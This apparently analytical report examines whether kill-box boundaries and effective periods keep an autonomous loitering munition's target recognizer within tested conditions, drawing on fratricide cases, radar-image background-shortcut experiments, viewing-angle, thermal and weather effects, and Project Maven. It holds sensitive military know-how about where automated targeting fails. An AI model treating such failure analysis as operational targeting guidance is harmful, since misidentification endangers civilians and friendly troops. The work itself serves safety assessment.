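Enforcement of a limit of place can fail because outsiders enter the area or because the force confined to it leaves. In the 1991 Gulf War, part of an American cavalry squadron crossed the boundary between two corps and fired on American engineers near some buildings, mistaking them for enemy troops. The engineers were waiting for a recovery vehicle, and the squadron killed one and wounded another. According to GAO's *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, a report by the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, the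 soldiers had not determined their own position. They also broke rules of engagement that prohibited them from firing below the boundary or firing unless fired upon.

The troops who came under attack at Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq, were where their orders had sent them. On 23 March 2003, a Marine battalion was to seize two bridges on the eastern side of the city, one over the Euphrates and one over the Saddam Canal to the north. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, investigated the attack, and Marine Corps University's official history of the battle draws on its report.

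Company B crossed the Euphrates first, turned east to avoid the main street, and got stuck in mud and sewage under a dry crust. Heavy radio traffic, buildings and power lines cut most of its communications. The commander of Company C saw no sign of Company B, concluded that it had gone straight ahead, and drove up the main street and over the canal. At about 13:00, he radioed the battalion commander that he held the northern bridge, but hardly anyone else heard him.

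Company B's forward air controller, who directed aircraft for it, therefore still believed his company was the farthest forward. It was under heavy fire, some of it from north of the canal. He called for any available aircraft, and two Air Force A-10 attack jets answered. He could see neither the jets nor the vehicles their pilots were describing. A standing battalion order prohibited attacks in those circumstances without the battalion commander's approval. He doubted he could reach the commander in time, and he cleared the pilots to attack anything north of the canal. He also told them no friendly forces were there, according to an Air Force report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*.

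The canal worked much as a kill box would, since the pilots could attack targets beyond it without a separate clearance for each one. They bombed and strafed Company C. Four of the company's vehicles then drove south with dead and wounded Marines. The pilots reported an armored column, and the controller, who had heard warnings of an Iraqi one, cleared them to attack it. They hit two of the vehicles south of the canal, outside the area he had originally given them.

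At one point the controller thought he saw American vehicles ahead and called off the attack. He asked the commander of Company B, who was nearby, whether theirs was still the leading unit. The commander said it was, and the attack resumed. Both men had missed the same radio message, so the commander's answer added no information. The attack stopped only after a lieutenant in Company C found a radio with a long antenna and got through to the battalion.

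Eighteen Marines died in the fighting that day. The investigators attributed eight deaths to enemy fire but could not determine the cause of the other ten, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). At least eight Marines testified that they saw comrades killed or wounded as the jets struck. The Associated Press' *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* (2004) reports that nobody had preserved the jets' gun camera tapes, and that the head of Central Command said this hampered the investigation.

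People made this error, and no recognizer was involved. The investigators said the direct cause was the controller's violation of the standing order, but they also cited the poor communications and the change of plan. They found that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. According to Marine Corps University, antiaircraft fire kept the jets high, where vehicles were difficult to identify. One pilot recognized pickup and flatbed trucks but later failed to recognize the Marines' amphibious vehicles.

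In terms of q, the controller assumed that every vehicle north of the canal was within his conditions, meaning that none was friendly. This was already false before he cleared the first attack, so a shorter period would not have made it true. The battalion had a rule that would probably have prevented the attack, but it worked only if an officer under fire waited for approval while he believed Marines might die. Sending a loitering munition north of the canal to attack armored vehicles would have relied on the same assumption, and the munition might have been harder to call off with nobody watching its video feed.

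Two incidents don't show how often such enforcement fails, especially since armies investigate failures and have little reason to record the times when units stayed out. But the incidents do show that a commander needs more evidence than a plan that puts friendly units elsewhere. The commander should ask for positions that the units themselves recently reported over a working link, and any second check should rely on a different source.

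### No direct measurements

The next step is to measure q inside actual kill boxes, or at least simulated ones, which no public study appears to have done. Military technical reports might contain such measurements, but these reports are harder to search and often restricted, so the lack of measurements in the open literature is only weak evidence that nobody has made them.

Several simulations include part of what such a study would need. *REBAR* (2026) tests a simulated military agent in varied light and weather and scores how it treats bystanders. The agent usually completed its mission but did not reliably avoid marking targets near civilians, even in the easier scenarios. Because researchers selected the scenarios, the test does not show how often each would occur in a particular area.

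*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) simulates platoons moving between boxes on a map. The simulation would be convenient for counting encounters if it included terrain and weather. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon that must decide whether to attack armored vehicles. It sets a minimum classifier accuracy of 88 percent and assumes that developers already know the classifier's accuracy from validation. In effect, it assumes that conditions during the attack match those during validation.

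Civilian engineers use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is supposed to work. Like a kill box, it often includes limits of place and time of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cautions that these domains can only approximate real conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that limits set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data that matter to its learned parts. The limits of a map square can differ from the conditions in a test report in the same way, but neither paper measures how large the mismatch is in a military area.

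Researchers could study this directly by choosing a few dozen 5-minute squares, flying a drone over each at different hours, and recording the ground cover, viewing angle and light for every vehicle. They could then compare these records with a recognizer's test report to find q for each square and see how much it changes from day to day. In peacetime they could do this for civilian traffic, which accounts for many of the possible false engagements. For enemy vehicles they would have to settle for military exercises, in which the opposing side at least tries to hide.

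## Does a bounded area keep the background the recognizer was tested on?

Suppose every tank in a recognizer's training photographs stood at the edge of a wood and every tractor stood in an open field. The recognizer could then score well by telling trees from furrows, because training adjusts the software until its answers match the labels and doesn't mark which part of the image is the vehicle. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A recognizer that relied on this one would mislabel a tank in a field or a tractor under trees.

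A boundary seems like a natural way to control the background, because the ground doesn't move. If a recognizer does well over dry grass and nobody knows how it does elsewhere, the staff can confine it to dry grass. How much this helps depends on how heavily recognizers rely on the background and how uniform the ground is inside a real boundary.

### Naming vehicles from the ground around them

Shaya tested how much the background reveals by removing the vehicle from radar images. The first images came from MSTAR, a U.S. collection from the 1990s, and show ten types of military vehicle, each in the center of a square 128 pixels wide. Shaya set the middle 96 by 96 pixels to zero, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a neural network to name the vehicle type from the frame. The network was right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 99.1 percent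 for the same kind of network on whole images.

Blanking a smaller square, 64 pixels wide, raised accuracy only to 74.9 percent, so the useful information is spread through the ground and not concentrated beside the vehicle. Training and test images in MSTAR share much of the same ground, which probably explains the result, but the collection details that could confirm this are not public. Schumacher and colleagues already described the problem of shared ground in 2004 and 2005 and warned against extrapolating from MSTAR scores to real conditions.

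A network given only the frame has to use the ground. Its score therefore proves that the ground identifies the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image would rely on the ground. Two earlier experiments that Shaya cites come closer to testing this. Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from images given to a classifier trained on whole images, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Some of that fall may be due to the blank pixels, which were absent from the training images. Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

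### A collection with five kinds of ground

These problems might come from MSTAR's grass background, and a more varied collection might avoid them. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a collection, built at China's National University of Defense Technology. It covers 40 models of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. A drone carried the radar around each site at heights of 120 to 400 meters to image the vehicles at four depression angles. Eight people collected the data over six months. Another 14 then spent about four months labeling the vehicles, using optical photographs and records of where the team had parked them.

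Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems, and finds 97,375 in the public release. The images are also limited in variety. Only 11 of the 40 models appear in woodland and on bare soil, most flights took place at night in light wind without rain, and the labelers had to leave out some vehicles that trees or buildings hid too well.

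In Liu and colleagues' standard test, the training and test images are random samples from all five scenes. In their scene-change test, a recognizer trains on sandstone and bare soil, then has to name vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. This change from open ground to cover is the one that matters for a munition, because engineers can easily park vehicles in the open for training images, while crews under threat look for cover.

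Ten classification methods scored between 76.4 and 96.4 percent on the standard test and between 12.9 and 33.6 percent on the scene-change test. The method that scored highest on the standard test correctly classified only 2.7 percent of the vehicles in woodland. Part of the gap may come from the standard test's larger training set, which has more than three times as many images.

### What happened in new scenes

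Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on this collection, with a square 80 pixels wide around each vehicle. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the network named correctly. For each row, Shaya trained and tested a network on the same kind of input. The scores for the training scenes come from images that Shaya held back from training.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
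|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Ground only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On the standard test, the network picked the correct model out of 40 in 63.3 percent of images with the vehicle blanked out. That is 25 times the rate for guessing, so using five scenes had not removed the shortcut. In new scenes, the network got only 6.9 percent right, and a network that saw only the position of the blank square got 5.2 percent. This suggests that most of what the network had learned was specific to the ground in the original scenes. The end of a long truck, or its radar shadow, may have stuck out of the blanked square, but these traces should have helped in the new scenes too. The check isn't perfect, because trees and buildings obscure some shadows.

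In the new scenes, hiding the ground improved the network's accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent because the ground had been causing errors.

However, those 8 points are a small part of the 74-point fall. A network given only an 80-pixel square around each vehicle fell almost as far, from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. That square still included some ground, since it has about three times the area of the box around a typical vehicle. Vehicles also look different in cluttered places. Liu and colleagues show buildings and roadside trees casting radar shadows over them, and echoes from nearby trees overlapping the vehicles' own. Stopping the network from using the shortcut would not fix these problems.

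Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a radar foundation model, which is a large network that had already learned general features from about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, so it was better at using the ground, although its radar training might have been expected to make it rely more on the vehicles. In the new scenes it named 16.8 percent of the vehicles from whole images and 26.1 percent from the vehicle alone. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned the texture of terrain in its early training, when it filled in hidden parts of radar images, but did not test this. In the official results the foundation model scored slightly higher than the other network, at 19.5 percent against 16.5, though both scores are too low to be useful to a commander. The ranking seems to depend on how each team trained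 the networks.

### From naming cars to finding tanks

The loitering munition must separate armored vehicles from everything else, while these tests require the network to name one model out of 40. Confusing two models of truck is an error in the tests but would not matter for the munition's task. The tests are harder in that respect, so 22.8 percent is not an estimate of how often the munition's recognizer would be correct. The test vehicles are also civilian. A tank may be easier to tell from a car than one car is from another, or it may be harder to find under a camouflage net.

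The tests are too easy in another respect. Each image is a small cutout that contains one vehicle, so the tests omit the search, the first stage of the three-stage design Zhou and colleagues describe. The network is never tested on a square kilometer of boulders, sheds and hedges with no targets in it, so the tests don't give a false alarm rate.

Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and its ATRNet-STAR experiments need replication. But the MSTAR result agrees with two decades of earlier work, and the score in new scenes is within the range that Liu and colleagues published. Shaya ran every experiment three times from different random starting points, and the results hardly varied.

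### Cameras and infrared sensors

For cameras, the evidence comes from detectors that search larger pictures for vehicles of any kind. Researchers usually score them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Missed vehicles and false detections both lower the score. The formula for q needs the share of correct answers, so average precision can't be used in it.

Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah at the same resolution, where they scored between 53 and 63. Adding artificial images in the style of Utah to the training raised the scores to between 69 and 75, so unfamiliar surroundings had caused at least some of the errors. Roads, light and the vehicles themselves also differ between the two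 places, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of the ground.

Infrared detectors have the same difficulty. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on three collections of infrared images taken from drones. It scored 63.3 on new images from those collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint and 25.6 on a fifth. The drone used for the fifth flew at only 5 to 20 meters, while most of the training images came from 80 meters or more, so much of the drop to 25.6 is probably due to the vehicles' apparent size and the viewing angle.

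The closest figure for false alarms comes from detectors of small drones. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that, on one set of images, 3 percent of detections were false when the detector had trained on the same collection, and up to 76 percent were false when it had trained on another. The 76 percent figure shouldn't be applied to tanks, but it shows that a detector in unfamiliar surroundings can raise many false alarms as well as miss real targets.

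### A fifth of the vehicles

The radar figures can go into the formula for q, the share of encountered objects within the tested range. If four-fifths of the vehicles are in familiar scenes and one-fifth in unfamiliar ones, then

expected accuracy = 0.8 × 96.8 + 0.2 × 22.8 = 82 percent.

Out of 100 vehicles, the recognizer would misidentify 18, about 15 of them among the 20 in unfamiliar scenes. If 70 of the 100 were in unfamiliar scenes (farmyards and the edges of woods), accuracy would fall from 82 to 45 percent.

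Even 82 percent is probably optimistic for a munition over real sandstone. The radar recorded each vehicle at each angle in several wavelengths and polarizations (orientations of the radar wave), so the images that Shaya held back for testing are likely to include near copies of training images. The images a munition records in the field would not have near copies in its training set.

The same calculation for the network that saw only the vehicle gives 81.9 percent, almost the same result. In familiar scenes, this network scores 2 points lower than the one that uses the background, but in unfamiliar scenes it scores 8 points higher, so it becomes the better choice once more than about 21 percent of the vehicles are in unfamiliar scenes. Engineers who expect the staff to keep a recognizer in familiar scenes, and who choose the version that scores best there, will choose the one that uses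 the background.

### How much the ground varies inside one square

Whether a fifth is a reasonable guess depends on the landscape. *Implication of modelling choices on connectivity estimation* (2024), a study of animal habitats, maps a 300 km² rural district of the Dordogne in southwestern France, an area equal to about five of the 5-minute squares at that latitude. The district contains grassland, cereal crops, walnut and chestnut orchards, deciduous forest, streams, a dense network of ponds and a few built-up areas. The map divides these into seven main classes and 23 subclasses. The study doesn't divide the site into squares, but it describes the landscape as a patchwork, so squares of 61 km² there are unlikely to be uniform.

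Ecologists have a standard measure for this kind of variety, the Shannon index. If pᵢ is the share of a cell's area in land-cover class i, the index is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

It is zero when a single class fills the cell and highest when all classes have equal shares. *Predicted decline in common bird and butterfly species despite conservation policy scenarios* (2025) calculates it for each square kilometer of a European grid from a public map, CORINE Land Cover. The paper uses 28 classes of farmland, forest, wetland and other open country, so the maximum is ln 28, about 3.3. *Relating Diversity and Human Appropriation from Land Cover Data* (2016) applies the same formula to 3,360 cells on Mallorca.

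The index H would be a poor guide for a headquarters, though its staff could calculate it for their kill boxes in an afternoon. H is 0.5 both for a square with four-fifths dry grass and one-fifth woodland and for a square with those proportions reversed, but a recognizer tested on grass would be much less reliable in the second. The staff would do better to add up the area in the tested classes and then find out where the vehicles are.

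They would also need a detailed map. The CORINE layers in the bird and butterfly study have cells 100 meters across, so a cell marked as pasture could contain a farmyard. *Continental-scale land cover mapping at 10 m resolution over Europe (ELC10)* (2021) presents a finer map and notes that existing maps miss hedge rows and the strips along field margins. Missing a hedge matters here because it is a good place to hide a vehicle, even though it takes up little of a square's total area.

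A boundary keeps out untested backgrounds better when the staff draw it to do so, for example by outlining a large pasture and leaving out the farm. In desert or steppe, a whole 5-minute square may contain only tested background.

What counts as the same ground is less clear. The label "dry grass" may appear in both the engineers' report and the map, but the engineers tested the recognizer in one particular field. Neither Shaya nor Liu and colleagues trained a network on one stretch of sandstone and tested it on another. If the networks learned the individual site rather than the type of ground, matching the labels would not be enough to keep the recognizer within its tested conditions.

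### When good results hide the problem

A recognizer may rely on the background even when it is trained and tested on the ground where it will operate, which would seem to be the safest case. Suppose an army has months of drone footage from one sector of a front, in which enemy tanks nearly always stand along tree lines and farm machinery stands in the fields. The recognizer learns to identify tanks by the tree lines, passes a test on more footage from the sector, and works well for weeks inside a kill box there. Because the boundary keeps it on ground where this shortcut works, neither the test nor the operations give anyone a reason to look for the shortcut.

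The ground inside the square can change quickly. Snow can cover all of it overnight. In early August the harvest is more likely, and it turns standing wheat into stubble within a day, while the land-cover map shows cropland before and after. Shelling, which a purple kill box permits, changes the ground even faster, leaving craters, scorched earth and burned-out vehicles.

Snow affects nearly every vehicle in the square at once, so q can drop from close to 1 to close to 0 in a single night. If the new ground were as unfamiliar as the new scenes in Shaya's experiment, accuracy would fall from 96.8 to 22.8 percent. The size of that drop is a guess, because the experiment included no snow, stubble or craters. A short effective period helps against slow changes in the background, but much less against sudden ones such as craters from artillery.

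Using the background as a shortcut can make a recognizer more accurate, but it can also cause errors even if an army checks before every launch that the ground hasn't changed. The recognizer's output depends on which vehicles stand on which ground, and a boundary doesn't keep that constant. When a farmer moves a tractor into the shade of the tree line, the trees and the tractor are both familiar and the map is still correct. The recognizer may still classify the tractor as a tank, because in all its training images the vehicles under the trees were tanks.

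Ordinary test scores do not show the difference. Shaya's two networks both scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images, although one was 6 points better at naming the vehicle when shown only the ground in the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for satellite-image models. Models that performed almost equally on clean images lost different amounts of accuracy under simulated changes in the atmosphere and the sensor, and their ranking changed.

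Shaya recommends publishing the scores for the ground alone and the vehicle alone next to every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs. If the score for the ground alone is high, a headquarters would know that good results in its sector may not hold after the first snow.

### Training on more kinds of ground

Engineers can also widen the range of ground on which the recognizer works. This seems possible, since in the standard test on ATRNet-STAR, the methods that failed in unfamiliar scenes did well when the training data included all five scenes. In the infrared experiment, Eker and colleagues added real images from the two new collections to the training data, and the detector's scores on those collections rose from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3. Its scores on the original collections did not fall.

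Extra training images need to show the kinds of scene the recognizer handles badly. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 5,453 artificial aerial views of nine kinds of scene, and used these to find where vehicle detectors did worst. They tested three detectors, each trained separately on three datasets. City scenes were a weak point in all nine combinations and industrial scenes in seven. The researchers then added about 2,000 real photographs of each weak scene type to training sets of 28,000 to 147,000 images. Average precision improved in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 points.

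The same number of randomly chosen images made two of the three detectors worse in most scenes. In Shaya's separate experiment on viewing angle, spreading a fixed number of training images over more angles also did not help. Panev and colleagues measured their improvements on the artificial images, so the gain on real ground could be smaller.

Another approach is to make the software separate the vehicle from its surroundings. Jang, Cho and Kim (2025) do this for radar images in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, without hand-drawn outlines of the vehicles. On ATRNet-STAR's standard images, their method scored about 44 percent on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, higher than the earlier methods they compared it with. The score measures how well the software finds the vehicle's outline, but doesn't measure whether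 it then identifies more vehicles correctly on new ground.

If wider training succeeds, more map squares fall entirely within the tested range, and the staff can worry less about where they draw the area's boundary. The engineers still have to test on each kind of ground they add.

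## Does a bounded area or period keep viewing angle, light and weather within tested limits?

A tank on dry grass looks different from overhead than from a low angle, at dusk than at noon, and in fog than in clear air. Any of these differences can take a recognizer outside its validity conditions, even on ground that the engineers tested thoroughly. The order's altitude limit restricts the viewing angle somewhat, and the permitted square and hours together determine the sun's position, but nothing in the order determines the weather.

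### What a change of angle costs

The clearest measurements of the effect of viewing angle come from a second experiment by Shaya, which again used ATRNet-STAR's radar images of 40 vehicle models. The images were taken at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network on the angles left out of its training. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle model, regardless of how many angles it trained on.

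Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The table gives the percentage of vehicles named correctly by networks trained at a single angle. Where the training and test angles are the same, the figure comes from images that Shaya held back from training.

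| Training angle | Seen at 15° | Seen at 30° | Seen at 45° | Seen at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

The same gap between training and test angles reduces accuracy much more at some angles than at others. A network trained at 45 degrees correctly identifies 72 percent of vehicles at 30 degrees but only 42 percent at 60. Shaya suggests that radar shadows and the strongest echoes change fastest when the radar points steeply downward, but did not test this.

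As with the experiments on background, these figures are not estimates of how often the loitering munition would be right. Training on much more data from each angle might also reduce the losses. The experiment did not test gaps smaller than 15 degrees. Networks score about 99 percent on the standard MSTAR test, where the gap is 2 degrees, so a small gap probably reduces accuracy only slightly, but these figures do not show how large the gap must be before the losses become serious.

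### How many angles one munition meets

If the munition flies at height h above the ground and a vehicle is at horizontal distance d, the depression angle θ is given by

tan θ = h / d.

At a height of 1 km, the munition sees a vehicle at 15 degrees from 3.7 km away, at 30 degrees from 1.7 km, at 45 degrees from 1 km and at 60 degrees from 0.6 km. All these distances fit easily into an area of 9.3 by 6.6 km, so its borders hardly restrict the viewing angle.

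If the munition flies in a circle with a radius of 1 km and a truck is parked 1.5 km from the center, the distance to the truck varies between 0.5 and 2.5 km, and the viewing angle between 63 and 22 degrees. At 100 km/h, the munition gets from one extreme to the other in just under two minutes, and it would complete about 32 circles in the full two hours. Only a vehicle at the exact center would stay at one angle, in this case 45 degrees.

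The viewing angle can change again during the attack. If the munition dives straight at a stationary vehicle, the angle stays the same because the munition descends along its line of sight. But if it first flies level toward the vehicle, the angle increases from 15 to 45 degrees in about a minute and a half. Software that rechecks the target before the dive may therefore do so at an untested angle, even if it first detected the vehicle at a tested one.

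For viewing angle, q has to be a share of looks, not of vehicles, because the same truck can be inside the tested range at one moment and outside it the next. If looks were split evenly among the four angles in the table, the network trained at 45 degrees would be right 62.5 percent of the time instead of 89 percent.

An altitude limit only partly controls viewing angle. With a maximum of 1 km above the ground, the munition can't see a vehicle 1.7 km away at more than 30 degrees, but it can still see nearby vehicles at steep angles and distant ones at shallow angles. If the engineers had tested the recognizer only between 30 and 45 degrees, a munition at 1 km would have to ignore every vehicle except those between 1 and 1.7 km from the point directly beneath it. That ring covers 6.3 km², about a seventh of the ground it can see at 15 degrees or steeper. The ring moves with the munition, so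 a staff officer can't draw it on a map as a fixed area.

Hills also change the viewing angle when the order gives the limit as an altitude above sea level. A munition 1,000 meters above a valley floor is only 700 meters above the top of a 300-meter hill. At a horizontal distance of one kilometer, its viewing angle is 45 degrees for a vehicle in the valley and 35 degrees for one on the hill.

However, the munition can calculate the angle from its height and the vehicle's position, which is much easier than determining what grows on the ground. Shaya proposes comparing each image's angle with those of the nearest training images of each candidate type, and deferring to an analyst when the gap is large. The loitering munition has no analyst, but it could keep circling until the vehicle came into the ring.

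### Confident errors

The comparison has to include every type of vehicle the munition might meet, because gaps in the training data for a few types can reduce accuracy on those types more than gaps for all types would. In a third experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 models at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of 10 other models only at 15. At 60 degrees, the networks identified those 10 models correctly 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when no model had training images at 60 degrees. They labeled nearly 90 percent of the images of the 10 models as one of the other 30. Shaya attributes this to the networks having learned to associate the steep view with the 30 models they had seen from that angle. The effect was small when the gap was only 15 degrees.

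If an army has photographed enemy tanks from every angle but local farm trucks only from low ones, its recognizer might label a truck seen from above as a tank. With the opposite imbalance, it would be more likely to miss tanks, which is also a failure but not a false engagement.

A U.S. Air Force test shows that the software's own confidence may stay high even when its accuracy is low. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (picked up by Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* in December 2021) describes an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was accurate "maybe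 about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time.

The 90 percent was therefore not a measured success rate. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed too, and Defense One gives no sample size. The 90 percent is still alarming, because raising the recognizer's threshold helps little if the wrong answers score as high as the right ones. Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One points out that militaries may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

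### The sun

The sun's position depends only on place, date and hour, so a map square and an effective period fix it almost exactly. Of all the conditions in a test report, it is probably the one that such limits control best.

Near Milan, the sun is 47 degrees above the horizon at 14:00 universal time on 8 August, and 27 degrees above it at 16:00. Over those two hours, the shadow of a vehicle 2.5 meters tall lengthens from 2.3 to 4.9 meters. If the engineers tested a camera-based recognizer only with the sun at least 30 degrees up, the staff should end the period at about 15:40. In Minneapolis, at nearly the same latitude, the same two hours fall in the morning, and the shadows get shorter. On 8 December, the sun in Milan sets before the two hours are over, so reusing the August times in an order will not give the same light.

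In a test report, light covers more than the sun's position. Even when that position is known, a tank may be in the shade of a barn, under thick cloud or behind smoke. At night, a low-light camera depends on the moon. The U.S. Army's *Battlefield Weather Effects*, an older field manual, warns that a bright moon can saturate night-vision devices, that heavy overcast can leave them too little light, and that a valley may be in shadow when there is enough light elsewhere. The moon's phase is as predictable as the sun's position, but predicting overcast requires a weather forecast, and predicting the valley's shadow requires a terrain model.

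### Thermal crossover

An infrared camera works without sunlight because it forms an image from the heat that objects radiate. A vehicle is visible only if it appears warmer or colder than the ground around it. Metal heats up and cools down faster than soil and plants, so a parked tank is warmer than the grass in sunshine and colder at night. In between, the two must reach the same temperature, which military forecasters call thermal crossover. The tank then disappears from the infrared image, though someone with binoculars might still see it clearly. According to the Air Force's *metsat glossary*, this happens just after dawn and usually near sunset.

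An effective period can avoid those hours, as 14:00 to 16:00 in August near Milan does. But the clock gives only a rough idea of when the contrast will vanish and for how long. The U.S. Army puts the crossover at a few seconds in bright sunshine and a number of minutes on cloudy days. The duration depends on how sensitive the camera is and how fast the temperatures are changing. If the camera needs a contrast of at least c, and the contrast is changing at a steady rate r as it passes through zero, the tank is invisible for

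2c / r.

If a thermal camera needs a temperature difference of at least 0.1 °C between a tank and its background, it cannot detect the tank while the difference passes through zero. This lasts 12 seconds if the difference changes by 1 °C a minute, and four minutes if cloud slows the change to 0.05 °C a minute.

Weather can also reduce the contrast at other times of day. Wind brings the tank and the grass closer to air temperature, and rain or snow cools both. On a gray, windy afternoon, the contrast could stay low for hours without any crossover.

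A tank's recent use also affects how it looks. A tank that has just driven in has a hot engine and exhaust, while one parked under trees since the morning has no heat source of its own. Rain may make the first tank easier to see, because it cools the surroundings but has little effect on the heat from the engine. Two identical tanks in the same square can therefore look quite different at the same time. One may be at crossover when the other isn't, so no effective period avoids crossover for every vehicle.

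The contrast depends on the type of surface as well as its temperature. *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics*, a training text for military weather forecasters, explains that some surfaces radiate less heat than others at the same temperature. An object at 27 °C that radiates only 76 percent as much as a perfect emitter looks to the camera as if it were about 7 °C. A corrugated metal shed can look cold on the hottest day of summer because it reflects the sky. Fresh paint, mud or a different kind of roof may therefore change the image a recognizer receives even when temperatures stay the same.

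After the crossover, the contrast returns with the opposite sign. A recognizer trained on pictures of warm tanks on cool grass must then recognize cool tanks on warm grass. If the engineers tested it only in daytime, it may do badly all night, not just during the few minutes when the tank is invisible.

Season also affects thermal contrast, even within the background. In *The Relation Between Isolated Tree Brightness Temperature and Grass Background Brightness Temperature*, Krusinger found that evergreen trees and cut grass differed by 4 to 5 °C in February and March, but by only 1 to 2 °C in July. At night the difference was smaller when the sky radiated more heat downward, as cloudy skies generally do. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers is still funding research on what controls thermal contrast, including a report on buried and surface targets by Rybarski, Korotkin and colleagues (2025),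 *Environmental Conditions Controlling Spatial and Temporal Thermal Contrast*.

### Weather is a forecast

If the staff set a period of 14:00 to 16:00 because they expect clear weather, the period still applies if the forecast is wrong. A shorter period helps a little. Suppose each of the two hours has a 90 percent chance of staying dry. The chance that both do is 81 percent if the hours are independent, and 90 percent if the weather in the first hour always continues into the second. Real weather is somewhere in between. Cutting the period to the first hour therefore raises the chance of staying dry throughout by at most 9 percentage points, and still leaves a 10 percent chance that the hour is wet.

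Choosing a smaller area does little to keep the weather within tested limits when a front covers a whole province. It may help with fog, which often settles in a valley and leaves the hills clear, but only if the staff know which valley is foggy.

The effect of weather depends on the sensor. Visible light has a short wavelength, and haze, smoke, dust and rain block it easily. Longer infrared wavelengths get through more of these but give a less detailed image, according to the U.S. Army. Radar works through cloud, though wet ground or snow may change the echoes.

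Bad weather can also take the viewing angle out of the tested range. Suppose the cloud base drops to 300 meters, and a munition with a camera has to descend from 1 km to that height to see the ground. A vehicle 1 km away along the ground would then appear at 17 degrees below horizontal instead of 45. The munition is still well below the order's maximum altitude, so that limit does not prevent the change. The Army manual describes a related problem with SADARM, an artillery munition that searched in a circle at a fixed angle as it fell. Low cloud drastically reduced its search area and search time.

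### Project Maven in the snow

There are few public figures on how much accuracy military recognizers lose in real rain, fog or snow. The best known concern Project Maven, a program the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later used on satellite images too. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told the online magazine The Wire China that when the U.S. military used it to help Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognize objects in snow. She said they also failed to recognize tanks, or to tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, and that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

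These scores are sometimes the only evidence available, but they don't measure the effect of snow, because the landscape, the targets and the weather all differed from those in the earlier training. In the Philippines, which had no snow and a largely green background, accuracy also fell to 30 percent or lower, according to Manson. Much of the loss in Ukraine might therefore have occurred even in summer.

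The scores began to recover after the military collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian armored column on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Discussing the same episode in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson speaks of retraining "overnight", but she stressed to The Wire China that the recovery took time. Either pace would be fast for a defense program, but snow can change the ground before the retraining is finished.

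Peck (1993), in *Thermal Variation in Vegetated or Snow-Covered Background Scenes*, compared backgrounds for infrared detection systems at a site in Vermont and found midwinter snow the most favorable, because the heat it radiates changes less than that of grass in summer. Summer grass could well be the harder background for an infrared recognizer trained in winter.

Researchers often simulate weather. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, added artificial rain to computer-generated pictures of vehicles in a desert. Simulated rain lets researchers compare recognizers under identical conditions, but real rain also cools the vehicles, turns the ground to mud and gets on the lens. Manson describes drone boats with a single camera, on which one drop of sea spray could interfere with tracking.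 Rain might cause the same problem for a munition with one camera.

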